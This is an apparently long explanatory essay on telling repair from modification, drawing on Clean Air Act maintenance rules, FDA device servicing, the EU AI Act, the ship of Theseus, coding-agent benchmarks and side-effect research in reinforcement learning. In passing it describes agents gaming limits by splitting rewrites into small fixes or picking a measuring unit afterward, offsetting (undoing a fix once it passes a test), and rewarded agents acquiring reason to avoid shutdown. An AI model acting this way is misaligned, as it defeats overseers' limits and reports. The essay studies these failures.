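The Clean Air Act defines a modification as "any physical change" to a source, or any change in how it operates, that increases its emissions. Almost every repair is a physical change, and a repair that lets an old boiler run for more hours a year may well increase emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore exempts routine maintenance, repair and replacement. Its officials decide what is routine by weighing the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work, and no single factor is decisive. A federal appeals court accepted this approach in 1990, in a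 case about the renovation of an aging coal-fired plant in Wisconsin. It rejected the owner's argument that replacing old equipment with similar equipment was not a change.

In 2003 the EPA tried to replace much of this judgment with what the Louisiana Law Blog calls a "bright-line test". Replacing a component with an identical or equivalent one would automatically count as routine if the work cost no more than 20 percent of the cost of replacing the whole process unit, which at a power plant means roughly everything that generates the electricity. The work also could not change the unit's basic design or take it beyond its existing emission limits. If a generating unit would cost $500 million to replace, its operator could spend up to $100 million on such parts without anyone weighing the five factors. Nakamura points out in *New York v. Environmental Protection Agency* that the exemption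 applied whether or not emissions rose.

The rule never took effect. A court suspended it while opponents challenged it. The EPA reconsidered the rule but kept it unchanged, as it announced in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Non-attainment New Source Review (NSR)* (2005). In March 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, struck the rule down in an opinion by Judge Rogers (2006).

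The EPA argued that "physical change" was ambiguous, so it could decide which replacements counted. The court replied that Congress had written "any" before the phrase, and Rogers wrote that an agency could ignore such a broad word only in "a Humpty Dumpty world." A change that fits any ordinary meaning of the phrase therefore falls under the Act if it increases emissions, and replacing a large piece of equipment clearly fits. The agency could excuse trivial increases, but it could not exempt work that raised emissions substantially because the work cost less than a fifth as much as a new unit.

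A 10 percent limit would have had the same problem as the 20 percent limit, because Congress had told the EPA to look at emissions and the rule was based on cost. A limit on changed lines can fail an agent's user in the same way if the user cares about behavior.

Comparing emissions also requires a baseline. A companion rule generally lets a factory operator choose any two consecutive years from the last ten, while power plants have a shorter window. This allows for fluctuations in business, but it also lets an operator choose the dirtiest two-year period, so that later emissions don't look like an increase. The same court upheld the ten-year window in 2005, but it sent back to the EPA a provision that excused operators from keeping certain records if they saw no reasonable possibility of a significant increase. The EPA had not explained how it would catch an operator's wrong prediction without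 those records.

### Servicing and remanufacturing medical devices

Hospitals often have medical devices repaired by firms other than the manufacturer, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes servicing a device from remanufacturing it. The FDA's *Remanufacturing and Servicing Medical Devices* defines remanufacturing as any work on a finished device that significantly changes its intended use or its performance or safety specifications. Servicing is repair or maintenance after the device has left the manufacturer. As RAPS (2024), a regulatory affairs society, summarizes the agency's view, a servicer intends to return the device to the use for which the manufacturer legally sold it. A firm that remanufactures a device takes on duties like those of a manufacturer and may need the FDA's permission to sell the result.

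The baseline is therefore a specification, whereas for a taxpayer it is the property's actual past condition. AgencyIQ's *FDA holds the line on remanufacturing definitions in newly finalized guidance* explains that servicing brings a device back to its baseline performance, while remanufacturing probably changes the baseline itself. Suppose a manufacturer specifies that an infusion pump delivers a drug to within 5 percent of the set dose. A technician who replaces a worn motor and confirms that the pump is again accurate to 5 percent has serviced it. If a different motor leaves the pump accurate only to 8 percent, the technician has probably remanufactured it, even though the pump works and the job took just as long.

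The FDA published its final guidance on the distinction in May 2024. It covers reusable devices in every risk class but, according to the FDA's slides on the guidance, not reprocessed single-use devices, so it would not help with a medical version of the refilled cameras. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Clarifies Distinction Between Device Remanufacturing and Servicing in Final Guidance* (2024) lists six guiding principles. The firm doing the work asks whether it changes the intended use, whether the activities "individually and cumulatively" change the specifications significantly, and whether the change requires a new submission to the FDA. It also checks the dimensions and performance of parts and materials, takes a risk-based approach, and documents its decisions.

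A technician can't return a device to its specifications if nobody has disclosed them. The FDA therefore recommends that manufacturers describe key performance and safety specifications in the labeling of reusable devices, as MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* reports. According to the law firm Snell & Wilmer's *A Deeper Dive into FDA Draft Guidance*, the agency's reason is that a firm without such instructions may remanufacture a device unintentionally. Coding agents face the same difficulty when a program has no written specification. The agent that wrote patch B could have left refunds alone if one line of documentation had explained what negative amounts were for.

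The FDA treats software more strictly than physical parts. MedTech Intelligence notes that the same definitions apply to both, but the guidance has separate methods for software. In the earlier draft, according to Snell & Wilmer, the agency listed activities that are probably not remanufacturing, such as backing up data, collecting system logs, managing user accounts and reading diagnostic information. None of these four involves rewriting the device's code. Most other software changes probably are remanufacturing.

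Under this approach, an outside firm that made a one-line correction like patch A to a medical device would start with a presumption against it. That seems harsh, but it can reasonably be defended. A new motor with the same ratings as the old one should behave the same way, and a technician can test it. The effects of a code change can be much harder to confine, particularly for someone who lacks the manufacturer's tests and design documents. The presumption makes less sense when the repairer has both, and the agency's general principles allow for that, because the question is still whether the device meets its specifications.

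### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, puts its strictest requirements on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as certain safety components. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name, must carry out a conformity assessment before release to show that the system meets requirements such as those on accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

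In the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed it. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance, and adds that the modified system should count as a new one. Paragraph 4 of *Article 43* then requires a new assessment, even if the same organization continues to use the system.

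Under the same paragraph, changes in a system that continues to learn while in use are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. The baseline can therefore include a range of future states as well as the system as released.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, because a broad initial assessment leaves fewer later changes that count as unplanned. The paper's main example is a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department then uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds in their attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyzes video recordings of candidates. This is likely to be a substantial modification, unless the provider anticipated it. Several smaller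 changes are less clear:

- The retailer uses the unchanged system for all its advertised jobs.
- It retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, and performance shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor supplied.
- The vendor replaces the underlying AI model with a newer version.

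The change of settings alters no code, but it can affect who gets an interview. Schnurr wants the Commission to support the test with criteria, a typology of changes, and lists of examples that meet the test and examples that don't. Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and the European Commission's *Article 96* shows that lawmakers kept this duty in 2026. In June 2026, Schnurr still described the guidelines as forthcoming.

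The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, offers some help with ordinary repairs. As Schnurr explains, software updates and repairs may count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. But if a fault has made a hiring system fail its accuracy requirement, a successful repair affects compliance by restoring it. Read literally, the definition might cover that repair. A more sensible reading would compare the repaired system with the one originally assessed and ask whether the work created a new or greater risk.

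Providers of most high-risk systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses carry out this assessment themselves. If another company substantially modifies the system, that company becomes the provider and takes on the duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the rules for this handover but not the definition of substantial modification. The first provider must now give the new one the technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The first provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

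The Omnibus also moved the start of the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until there are "significant changes in their designs", although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This is a second test with different wording, and the Omnibus does not define what makes a design change significant. The exemption may also give providers a reason to leave an old system alone or to call a redesign maintenance, much as the Clean Air Act has done for operators of old power plants.

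The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models that other companies build into their own products. A company that trains such a model further might count as the provider of a new model. The European Commission (2025) set a threshold for this in guidelines from July 2025. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25. Most companies use far less than that. Those that exceed the threshold have to document only their changes and the new training data.

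A modifier often doesn't know how much computation went into training the original model. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the modifier can't estimate it either, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk, the most capable class, and a third of 10^23 for others. According to the firm, the European Commission's underlying concern is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which it assumes has occurred when a modification exceeds the threshold. Computation is an imperfect measure of such a change, since a short round of training on carefully chosen data can change how a model behaves, while a long one may add little. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that each case still needs its own assessment.

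The threshold also depends on who does the work. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), it applies only to downstream companies. When the original provider trains its own model further, the result counts as the same model, however much computation it uses. This is a convenient way to assign duties, because the original provider already has them all. But it is not much use for deciding whether a model has become something else, since two companies could do identical work and have their results classified differently.

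### Choosing the unit

A percentage limit on changes means little until someone decides what to measure the change against. Suppose patch C rewrites all 40 lines of a function in the 800-line invoicing program, which is part of the firm's 40,000-line accounting software. The patch replaces 100 percent of the function, 5 percent of the program and 0.1 percent of the accounting software. A 20 percent limit would forbid the patch if applied to the function, but permit it if applied to the program or the accounting software as a whole.

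Judging changes against a small unit makes it harder to hide a large replacement, which is why the tax rules treat a building's plumbing separately. But it can miss effects outside that unit. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Two other systems use that estimate, one to suggest doses of anesthetic and the other to decide how readily to raise an alarm after surgery. The first system's provider recalibrates it within a plan declared in advance, and the estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. On its own, this is probably not a substantial modification. But the other two systems now receive scores outside the range for which their makers validated them, and the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

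A reviewer may therefore need one unit for judging how much an agent replaced and a larger one for judging the effects of the change. For patch C, the first could be the function and the second everything that reads the invoices, including the customers' bookkeeping software. It would be best to choose both units before the work starts, as the tax rules do, because an agent that chooses the unit afterwards can nearly always find one large enough to make its patch look small.

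### Numerical thresholds and case-by-case judgment

Justice Black objected to lists of factors in patent law because a supplier could not know the answer in advance. Numerical thresholds make the answer more predictable, but regulators have used them in different ways. The EPA's 20 percent threshold gave a complete exemption, so the mistake of measuring cost mattered a great deal. The Commission's one-third threshold is an assumption about how a vaguer standard applies, and it allows exceptions.

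A business that meets the tax safe harbor can deduct the cost, and one that does not may still qualify for the deduction under the ordinary tests. Another safe harbor lets small businesses deduct all their spending on a building that cost no more than $1 million, as long as the year's total stays within $10,000 or 2 percent of the building's cost, whichever is lower. Some real improvements will be deducted under this rule, which the IRS accepts because the amounts are small and disputes over them would be expensive.

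A firm could give a coding agent a similar rule that requires a special explanation only for fixes longer than ten lines. Patch A would pass and patch C would need an explanation, but patch B, with four lines, and patch E, with one, would also pass. The firm would have to exclude patches that change behavior that was not faulty or that leave the fault in place, just as the routine-maintenance safe harbor excludes betterments and adaptations. Someone would still have to judge whether an exclusion applies. The ten-line limit mainly saves reviewers from demanding an explanation for every small fix.

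A record matters most when the person who made the judgment had a stake in the outcome. The FDA's principle on documentation and the court's objection to missing emissions data both address this problem. The record need not be long. For patch C, the agent could note that it replaced the library, that last month's orders produced the right invoices, and why correcting the loop would not have been enough. If it can't explain why the smaller fix was not enough, the reviewer has good reason to ask for patch A instead.

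## When many repairs add up to a different system

Most of the legal tests judge one piece of work at a time. Over ten years, a firm may make hundreds of fixes to a program. Each fix could pass those tests even if together they produce a different program that nobody decided to have. Judging whether this has happened requires knowing what a program must keep to remain the same program.

### The ship of Theseus

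Plutarch wrote that the Athenians preserved the ship of Theseus by replacing its timbers as they rotted, and that philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. They were asking whether it was one and the same thing, which is different from asking whether it looked the same, since two copies of a program can be exactly alike and still be two copies.

In 1655, Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder by supposing that someone had kept the old planks and later reassembled them in their original order. There would then be two ships, each with a good claim to be the ship of Theseus, but they can't both be it. Hobbes thought the answer depends on the name we use when we ask whether something is the same thing. If "ship" means certain matter in a certain shape, then a ship with none of its original timber is a different ship, and one with some of it is partly the same and partly not.

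In software, the equivalent of Hobbes's second ship is routine. Version-control systems keep past versions of code, so anyone at the firm could retrieve the original invoicing program and run it beside the current one. The firm would still call the current one "our invoicing program" and the original an old copy, even though the old copy has all the original code.

### Four accounts of sameness

Two invented cases help compare the main answers. In the first, the firm's programmers replace every line of the invoicing program over ten years, but each order still produces the same invoice. In the second, someone changes one word in the heading, from "Invoice" to "Estimate", and the firm starts sending the document to people who haven't ordered anything. The calculation is the same, but the document is no longer a request for payment.

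| What has to persist | All code replaced, same invoices | One word changed, new purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity through gradual change | Same program | Same program |
| Material | Different program | Nearly the same |
| Function | Same program | Different program |
| The maker's intentions | Same program | Same program |
| The users' intentions | Same program | Different program |

**Gradual continuity** fits how people usually talk about old ships and old programs. It also explains why patch D, which replaces everything at once, seems different from ten years of small changes. But a shipwright could turn a ship into a chapel one plank at a time, and few people would say that the ship still existed. The philosopher David Wiggins and others therefore require the thing to stay the same kind of thing throughout. We mostly sort artifacts by what they are for, so this requirement makes function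 relevant again.

Roderick Chisholm defended a strict version of **sameness of material**. He held that an object has its parts necessarily, so a ship that loses one plank is then a different object, and we call it the same ship only in a looser sense. Even patch A would then produce a different program, so this view can't distinguish a repair from a transformation. A graded version uses the share of original lines that survive. That share is easy to measure and matters to a programmer who has to understand the code, but it shows almost nothing about what happened to the program that now prints estimates.

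**Sameness of function** goes back at least to John Locke, who described a watch as parts organized for a certain end. This criterion gives the expected answer in both cases, but the result depends on how specifically we describe the function. Patch D preserves the program's function if that function is to issue correct invoices, but not if it includes a layout that customers' software can read. Function also can't mean what the program actually does, because the faulty program was still an invoicing program even though it never issued a correct invoice.

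The remaining test is what somebody meant the program to do. Amie Thomasson holds that **the maker's intentions** largely settle what kind of thing an artifact is, but its users may see its purpose differently. Suppose the original programmer never thought about refunds, and the clerks discovered that negative amounts worked. Patch B would then remove nothing the programmer intended, but it would remove a function the clerks need every week.

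The users have the better claim here because they bear the loss, but what they rely on can't settle every case. If a customer's bookkeeper had learned to add the missing last line by hand, patch A would make the bookkeeper count it twice, but nobody would call patch A a transformation for that reason. For an agent making repairs, the most useful standard is probably the function that the firm and its users could reasonably expect, and how much of the code survives is a separate concern for its maintainers.

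### Replacing parts one at a time

Under *Aro*, the car-top case, owners of a patented article may replace its unpatented parts one at a time without limit, even if no original part remains. The best argument for this rule is that the last replacement is no different from the first. In his separate opinion in that US Supreme Court case, Justice Black discussed an earlier case about a copying machine whose gelatin band could make up to about a hundred copies. An owner who wanted 10,000 copies would need about a hundred bands. If the first new band is a repair, it is hard to see why the hundredth would not be. The same reasoning applies to an owner who replaces different parts in turn.

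A limit would also be hard to apply. A court would have to choose a number, and the buyer of a used machine would have to find out how much of the allowance earlier owners had used. And as with the converted canning machines, the work doesn't produce a second copy.

The main argument against the rule is that it can treat the same result differently depending on how the parts were replaced. Black accepted that if an accident destroyed the whole top, replacing it without permission would infringe the patent. Yet an owner who replaced the fabric, the frame and the wiping arm in three different years would end up with an equally new top without infringing. Someone who wanted a new top could try to get one lawfully by replacing the parts on successive days. The Court's requirement that the article as a whole be spent does not prevent this, because the top works at every stage.

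*Aro* also suggests an answer to Hobbes's puzzle. The Athenians would be repairing their ship, while whoever assembled the discarded planks would probably be making a new one, much as the cotton-tie defendants made new ties from scrap.

The argument for *Aro*'s rule is weaker when an agent does the work. The rule protects owners, who choose each replacement themselves, against a seller who wants to sell them another article. When a coding agent chooses what to replace, the owner needs protection from the agent's choices. A firm that approves 40 small patches has not necessarily approved their combined effect. The fortieth patch may be no worse than the first, and so no more to blame, but the firm can still ask what all 40 did together.

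### How small changes accumulate

Suppose each fix rewrites a random 3 percent of a program's lines and the program stays the same length. An original line has a 97 percent chance of surviving each fix, so the expected share of original lines remaining after *n* fixes is 0.97ⁿ.

| Number of fixes | Original lines left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 23 | 50% |
| 40 | 30% |
| 76 | 10% |

In the 800-line invoicing program, each fix would rewrite 24 lines, which a reviewer can read in a few minutes. Forty fixes would rewrite 960 lines, more than the program contains, but about 237 original lines would survive because later fixes would often rewrite lines that earlier ones had already replaced.

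The 30 percent figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it depends heavily on the assumption that fixes are random. If all 40 fixes rewrote the same 24 lines, 97 percent of the original program would survive. If no fix touched a line that an earlier one had rewritten, none of the original program would be left after 34 fixes. Real changes tend to cluster. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected sequences of three changes from real Python projects. Of the 200 second and third changes, 122 touched a file that the developers had changed earlier in the sequence.

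A limit on each fix doesn't limit the total change, because each fix is compared with the program the previous fix left. If each fix can move the program at most *d* from the version before it, *n* fixes can move it as far as *n* × *d*, so the total is limited only if *n* is too. Lowering the allowance from 3 percent to 1 percent mostly delays the change. Random fixes would then reduce the original lines to 30 percent after about 121 fixes instead of 40. An agent could also get around a 3 percent limit, perhaps unintentionally, by delivering a 12 percent rewrite as four separate fixes.

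Behavior can also drift when everyone intends to preserve it. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested language models on modernizing old code without changing what it does. On snippets that needed no real modernization, 7.0 percent of the responses silently changed the behavior. On snippets where an obvious update would alter the meaning, 39.7 percent did. One common mistake involved division in Python 2, which rounds down when both numbers are integers. If each rewrite independently had a 7 percent chance of changing behavior, the chance that 40 rewrites would all preserve it would be between 5 and 6 percent. Good tests would catch some of these errors, but the results suggest that replacing every line while keeping every invoice the same is harder than it sounds.

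### Agents that build on their own changes

Many coding benchmarks give an agent a fresh copy of a project for each task, so its earlier changes never affect its later work. Several groups removed this reset in 2026.

In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) arranged 304 real bug fixes from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, nearly all of them three bugs long. Seven models tried to fix each bug starting from the original developers' code, and again starting from the code their own earlier fixes had produced. On average they fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs when starting from the developers' code and 36.5 percent when starting from their own. Later bugs were not harder in themselves, since GPT-5.5 fixed 75.9 percent of third bugs starting from the developers' code but only 28.2 percent starting from its own. Letting the models keep their earlier conversations barely helped.

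Jin and colleagues then looked at failures that occurred only on the agent's own code. Among those they could trace to a single shared file, the earlier patch had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In one chain, an agent rewrote three files unrelated to the bug, and all eight tests for a later bug failed as a result. In another, the agent changed only the two files that the bug report named, while the developers had changed five, and a later test failed because the other changes were missing.

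The nine-to-one ratio is a limited argument against minimal fixes because it measures each patch against what the developers did. Developers sometimes reorganize code while fixing a bug, and an agent that fixes only the reported bug will then appear to have changed too little. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements that nobody could infer from the earlier bug reports. Their result is good evidence that a narrow fix can make later work harder, but weaker evidence that the agent misjudged the scope of its task.

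To find out where the difficulty comes from, Pan and colleagues ran five coding systems with two models on 100 sequences of three changes, a mixture of bug fixes, new features and other work. Agents attempted each second and third task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. When all tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points.

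Most of this gap came from faults already in the inherited code. In 68 percent of the pairs, the agent's own code was failing earlier tests before the new task began, and only 1.9 percent of those tasks ended with every test passing. Where the inherited code passed all earlier tests and had not already solved the next task, agents did about as well as on the developers' code. Whether an agent's earlier patch was longer than the developers' did not predict failure. This suggests that incomplete repairs and broken behavior harmed the next agent's work more than extra changed lines did, although a human reviewer may object to the extra lines.

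Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that agent-written code can be harder for agents to work on than human code, even when it passes its tests. They deleted the bodies of functions in real projects, had agents rewrite them, and kept only versions that passed the existing tests. Agents then tried to resolve a further issue on either the agent's version or the human original. The agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points.

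The usual measures of complexity didn't explain the difference. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code checked its input or handled errors, for example by adding a check that rejected values the original accepted, as Patch B does. When building on agent code led to failure but building on human code did not, the second agent left the altered behavior unchanged 85.9 percent of the time. Another language model, acting as a judge, linked the failed test directly to that behavior in about a fifth of the cases, so most of the failures had some other cause or none that Patel and colleagues could identify.

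The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. When Pan and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the earlier tests still passed, they could rule out a disadvantage of more than half a point. On the new task alone, their data don't rule out a drop of nearly four points, which is close to the average drop of about four that Patel and colleagues report for bug fixes. Passing the old tests matters, but it doesn't show that untested uses, such as a refund, still work.

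Longer sequences show a similar pattern of breakage:

- Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, used 100 tasks that each covered an average of 233 days and 71 changes in a project's history. One agent wrote requirements and another carried them out, for up to 20 rounds. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without at some point breaking a test that had passed. Only two models managed it in more than half.
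- Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, gave agents 98 larger stages of development from seven projects. Scores were above 80 percent when each stage started from correct code, but the best score was 38.03 percent when agents built on their own work. They kept adding features that worked at a fairly steady rate, while the damage to existing features accumulated.

These projects include much more new development than a series of minimal fixes would, so the figures can't be used to predict what 40 small repairs would do. The figures also go out of date quickly, since Chen and colleagues found that newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company. The gap between a model's scores when it works on correct code and when it works on its own code is more informative than any single score, because the tasks are the same in both cases.

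Code can also become harder to work with while its tests still pass. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models write programs from scratch and extend them through 196 stages across 36 problems. In 77 percent of runs, the program's complexity became more concentrated in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. In one program, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages because the agent kept adding branches to it.

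The same measure rose in 53 percent of 473 human-maintained projects. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agents had to add new functions at each stage, while the human projects were established and many of their changes were probably smaller. A prompt warning against needless code cut GPT-5.5's average from 0.49 to 0.21, but GPT-5.5 also passed all the tests at fewer stages. For most models, the prompt improved the starting point but didn't stop the decline.

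Repeated changes don't always move a program further from the original. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) found that models repeatedly asked to make code more readable made unnecessary changes at first and then mostly settled down, although prompts that stressed renaming kept producing changes. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) found that agents repeatedly asked to restructure code tended to make it longer, and could undo and redo their own work. When agents undo their own work, the final program may be close to the original, even though somebody had to review every change.

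### Keeping track of the total

A limit on total drift needs an approved reference version that changes only when the firm approves another. If every accepted fix automatically became the new reference, the limit would again apply only to one fix at a time. The record of drift also has to be kept with the program rather than by the agent. In the studies by Pan and colleagues and by Orlanski and colleagues, each task began without the earlier conversation, so an agent could not have kept it itself.

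For the code, the firm would record how many lines of the reference version survive, which measures how much the program has changed, and how many lines the fixes have rewritten in total, which also counts work that agents later undid. Version-control systems already store most of this information, although they can show a block of code as replaced when it was only moved or re-indented.

To check for changes in behavior, the firm could save the reference version's output for a fixed set of orders, including a refund and an order with only one line, and rerun them after every fix. It would correct the known fault in the saved output so that patch A did not count as drift. It would also need to record which later changes it had asked for. If the firm adopts a new tax rate, every invoice changes, but that is not overreach. Pan and colleagues had to make a similar allowance when they dropped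 old tests that the developers had deliberately made obsolete.

None of these records would show that the firm now uses the program for estimates. To catch that change, somebody has to write down what the program is for and who relies on its output, and check periodically that this is still true.

The firm also has to decide what happens when the program reaches the limit. If the firm allows 30 percent of the original lines to be replaced and each fix rewrites a random 3 percent of the program, the twelfth fix will probably exceed that limit. That fix may be as necessary as the first, and rejecting it would leave customers with wrong invoices. The firm would do better to accept the fix and have someone compare the whole program with the reference version before the agent makes another.

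## Which earlier state a repair should restore

Saved output from a reference version helps to judge a repair only after someone has corrected the known fault in that output, which requires knowing what the right output would have been. An agent that finds a broken program often has to work out the right output for itself.

Researchers who study side effects, which are changes an agent causes during a task that the task did not call for, have examined the choice of a comparison state most closely. Most of this research concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. To discourage side effects, the designer subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows with the difference between the actual state of the world and the comparison state, called the baseline. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*,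 Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) separated the choice of baseline from how the difference is measured, and showed that a poor baseline can produce bad behavior by itself.

### Three baselines for side effects

The simplest baseline is the **starting state**, the world as it was when the agent began. The world also changes without the agent, so a penalty for departing from this baseline can apply even to the moving hands of a clock, as Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency*.

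Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting state as a baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer who eats it. The agent only has to reach a certain square, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. Under two of the three measures of difference from that state, the agent therefore took the dish off the belt. They call this interference, meaning that the agent blocks a change that would have happened without it.

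The **inaction baseline** is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to take it away. This baseline causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent keeps incurring a penalty for it. Its best plan is to take the vase off, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break.

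This is offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its own earlier actions. Most versions of the penalty led to offsetting in the vase test. The exceptions were mainly versions that penalized only irreversible losses. Under those versions, moving a vase incurred no penalty because the agent could always put it back.

Turner and colleagues introduced the **stepwise inaction baseline** to prevent offsetting. It compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline did well in both the sushi and vase tests.

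The stepwise version alone misses delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase hasn't broken yet, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. To catch such effects, the agent has to simulate the future twice, once after its action and once after doing nothing, and compare the two.

Even with this addition, the stepwise baseline can go wrong. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that goes out shopping. The agent has to open the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. It is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Closing it would also be offsetting, but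 in this case offsetting is desirable.

| Does the agent behave as people would want? | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the customer's sushi alone | Often not | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps the rescued vase off the belt | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| Closes the door behind it | Yes | Yes | No |

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why an agent should offset opening the door but not taking the vase off the belt. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, whereas keeping the vase intact is the reason for taking it off the belt. Designers usually reward the completion of a task and can't list everything that should follow from it, so the penalty falls on the consequences that made the task worth doing.

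Krakovna and colleagues (2020) suggest keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for real damage. They add that some tasks have no clear point of completion, and that an agent that keeps earning rewards has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

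### Why repairs need a fourth baseline

Each of these problems could arise while an agent repairs the invoicing program. Under the starting-state baseline, the agent might delete a new tax rate that a colleague entered during the repair. Under the inaction baseline, it might correct the loop, wait until the patch passes a test, and then put the "- 1" back. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that paused the nightly mailing of invoices to keep more wrong ones from going out would have no reason to restart it.

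Repairs pose a further problem because the fault exists before the agent starts work. The fault is part of the starting state, would remain if the agent did nothing, and is still present at every step until the agent removes it. Measured against any of the three baselines, the fault therefore counts as normal and removing it counts as an impact.

Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline assumes something about how the world already suits people's purposes. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world was well arranged when the agent began. The inaction baseline assumes that the processes then under way were arranging it well, and the stepwise baseline assumes that those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. In a broken program, these assumptions fail in the part the agent has to repair.

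A defender of the three baselines could reply that they were never meant to define success. Krakovna and colleagues say in the 2020 paper that a baseline represents the default outcome, which may be bad, and that the agent isn't responsible for bad outcomes it did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise describes these baselines as reference points for measuring impact rather than standards for judging performance. If the reward for a successful repair is large enough, the agent will make the repair despite the penalty.

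That reply is fair when somebody has specified the reward properly. But the clerk gave the agent only one sentence, and a penalty measured from the faulty program encourages the agent to repair too little. A patch that restored the last line only on single-line orders would change fewer invoices than patch A, so its penalty would be smaller.

Judging a repair's harm by comparison with inaction is more dangerous when a fault is getting worse. Krakovna and colleagues mention an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car counts as harmless. Similarly, if a full disk is about to destroy the firm's invoice records, an agent that deletes half of them to free space has done no harm by this measure.

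Designers can choose a reference other than doing nothing. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm by comparing the agent's action with a reference action, which the designer can specify in advance or take from a baseline policy. For example, a doctor could compare surgery with a less invasive treatment. Such a reference helps where inaction is a poor standard, but any action available now still starts from the broken program.

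A repair therefore needs a fourth baseline, which is the system as it worked before the fault or as it was meant to work. The two are the same if the program once produced correct invoices. But if the loop has always been wrong, only the intended state can serve as the baseline. The tax rule's comparison with the condition before damage ran into the same difficulty.

The agent shouldn't apply the fourth baseline to the whole program, though. Suppose the program worked in March, broke in April and gained a new tax rate in May. Restoring the March version would bring back the last line but remove the new tax rate. Or suppose the manual specifies that dates start with the day, but the program has always put the month first and customers are used to it. An agent that used the manual as its baseline would have a reason to overreach by changing the dates too.

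The best baseline for the clerk's request is today's program, changed only so that every line of the order appears on the invoice. Old versions and manuals are useful as evidence about that change.

### Evidence of the intended state

**The last working version** is good evidence of what to restore if the fault is recent. The firm can look for the newest saved version that still produces a correct invoice. If it tests the middle version each time and discards half of those remaining, it needs about ten tests to search 1,000 versions. Comparing the version it finds with the next one often makes the change that caused the fault easy to see.

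But the current code may be the same as the last working code if the fault came from a change outside the program. Suppose orders used to end with a blank line, and a programmer wrote the "- 1" to skip it. When the order system stopped adding the blank line, the same loop began to drop goods from the invoice. An agent that looked only at the program's own history would find nothing to restore. It might also miss that patch A would add a blank line to the invoice whenever the firm invoiced an old order again.

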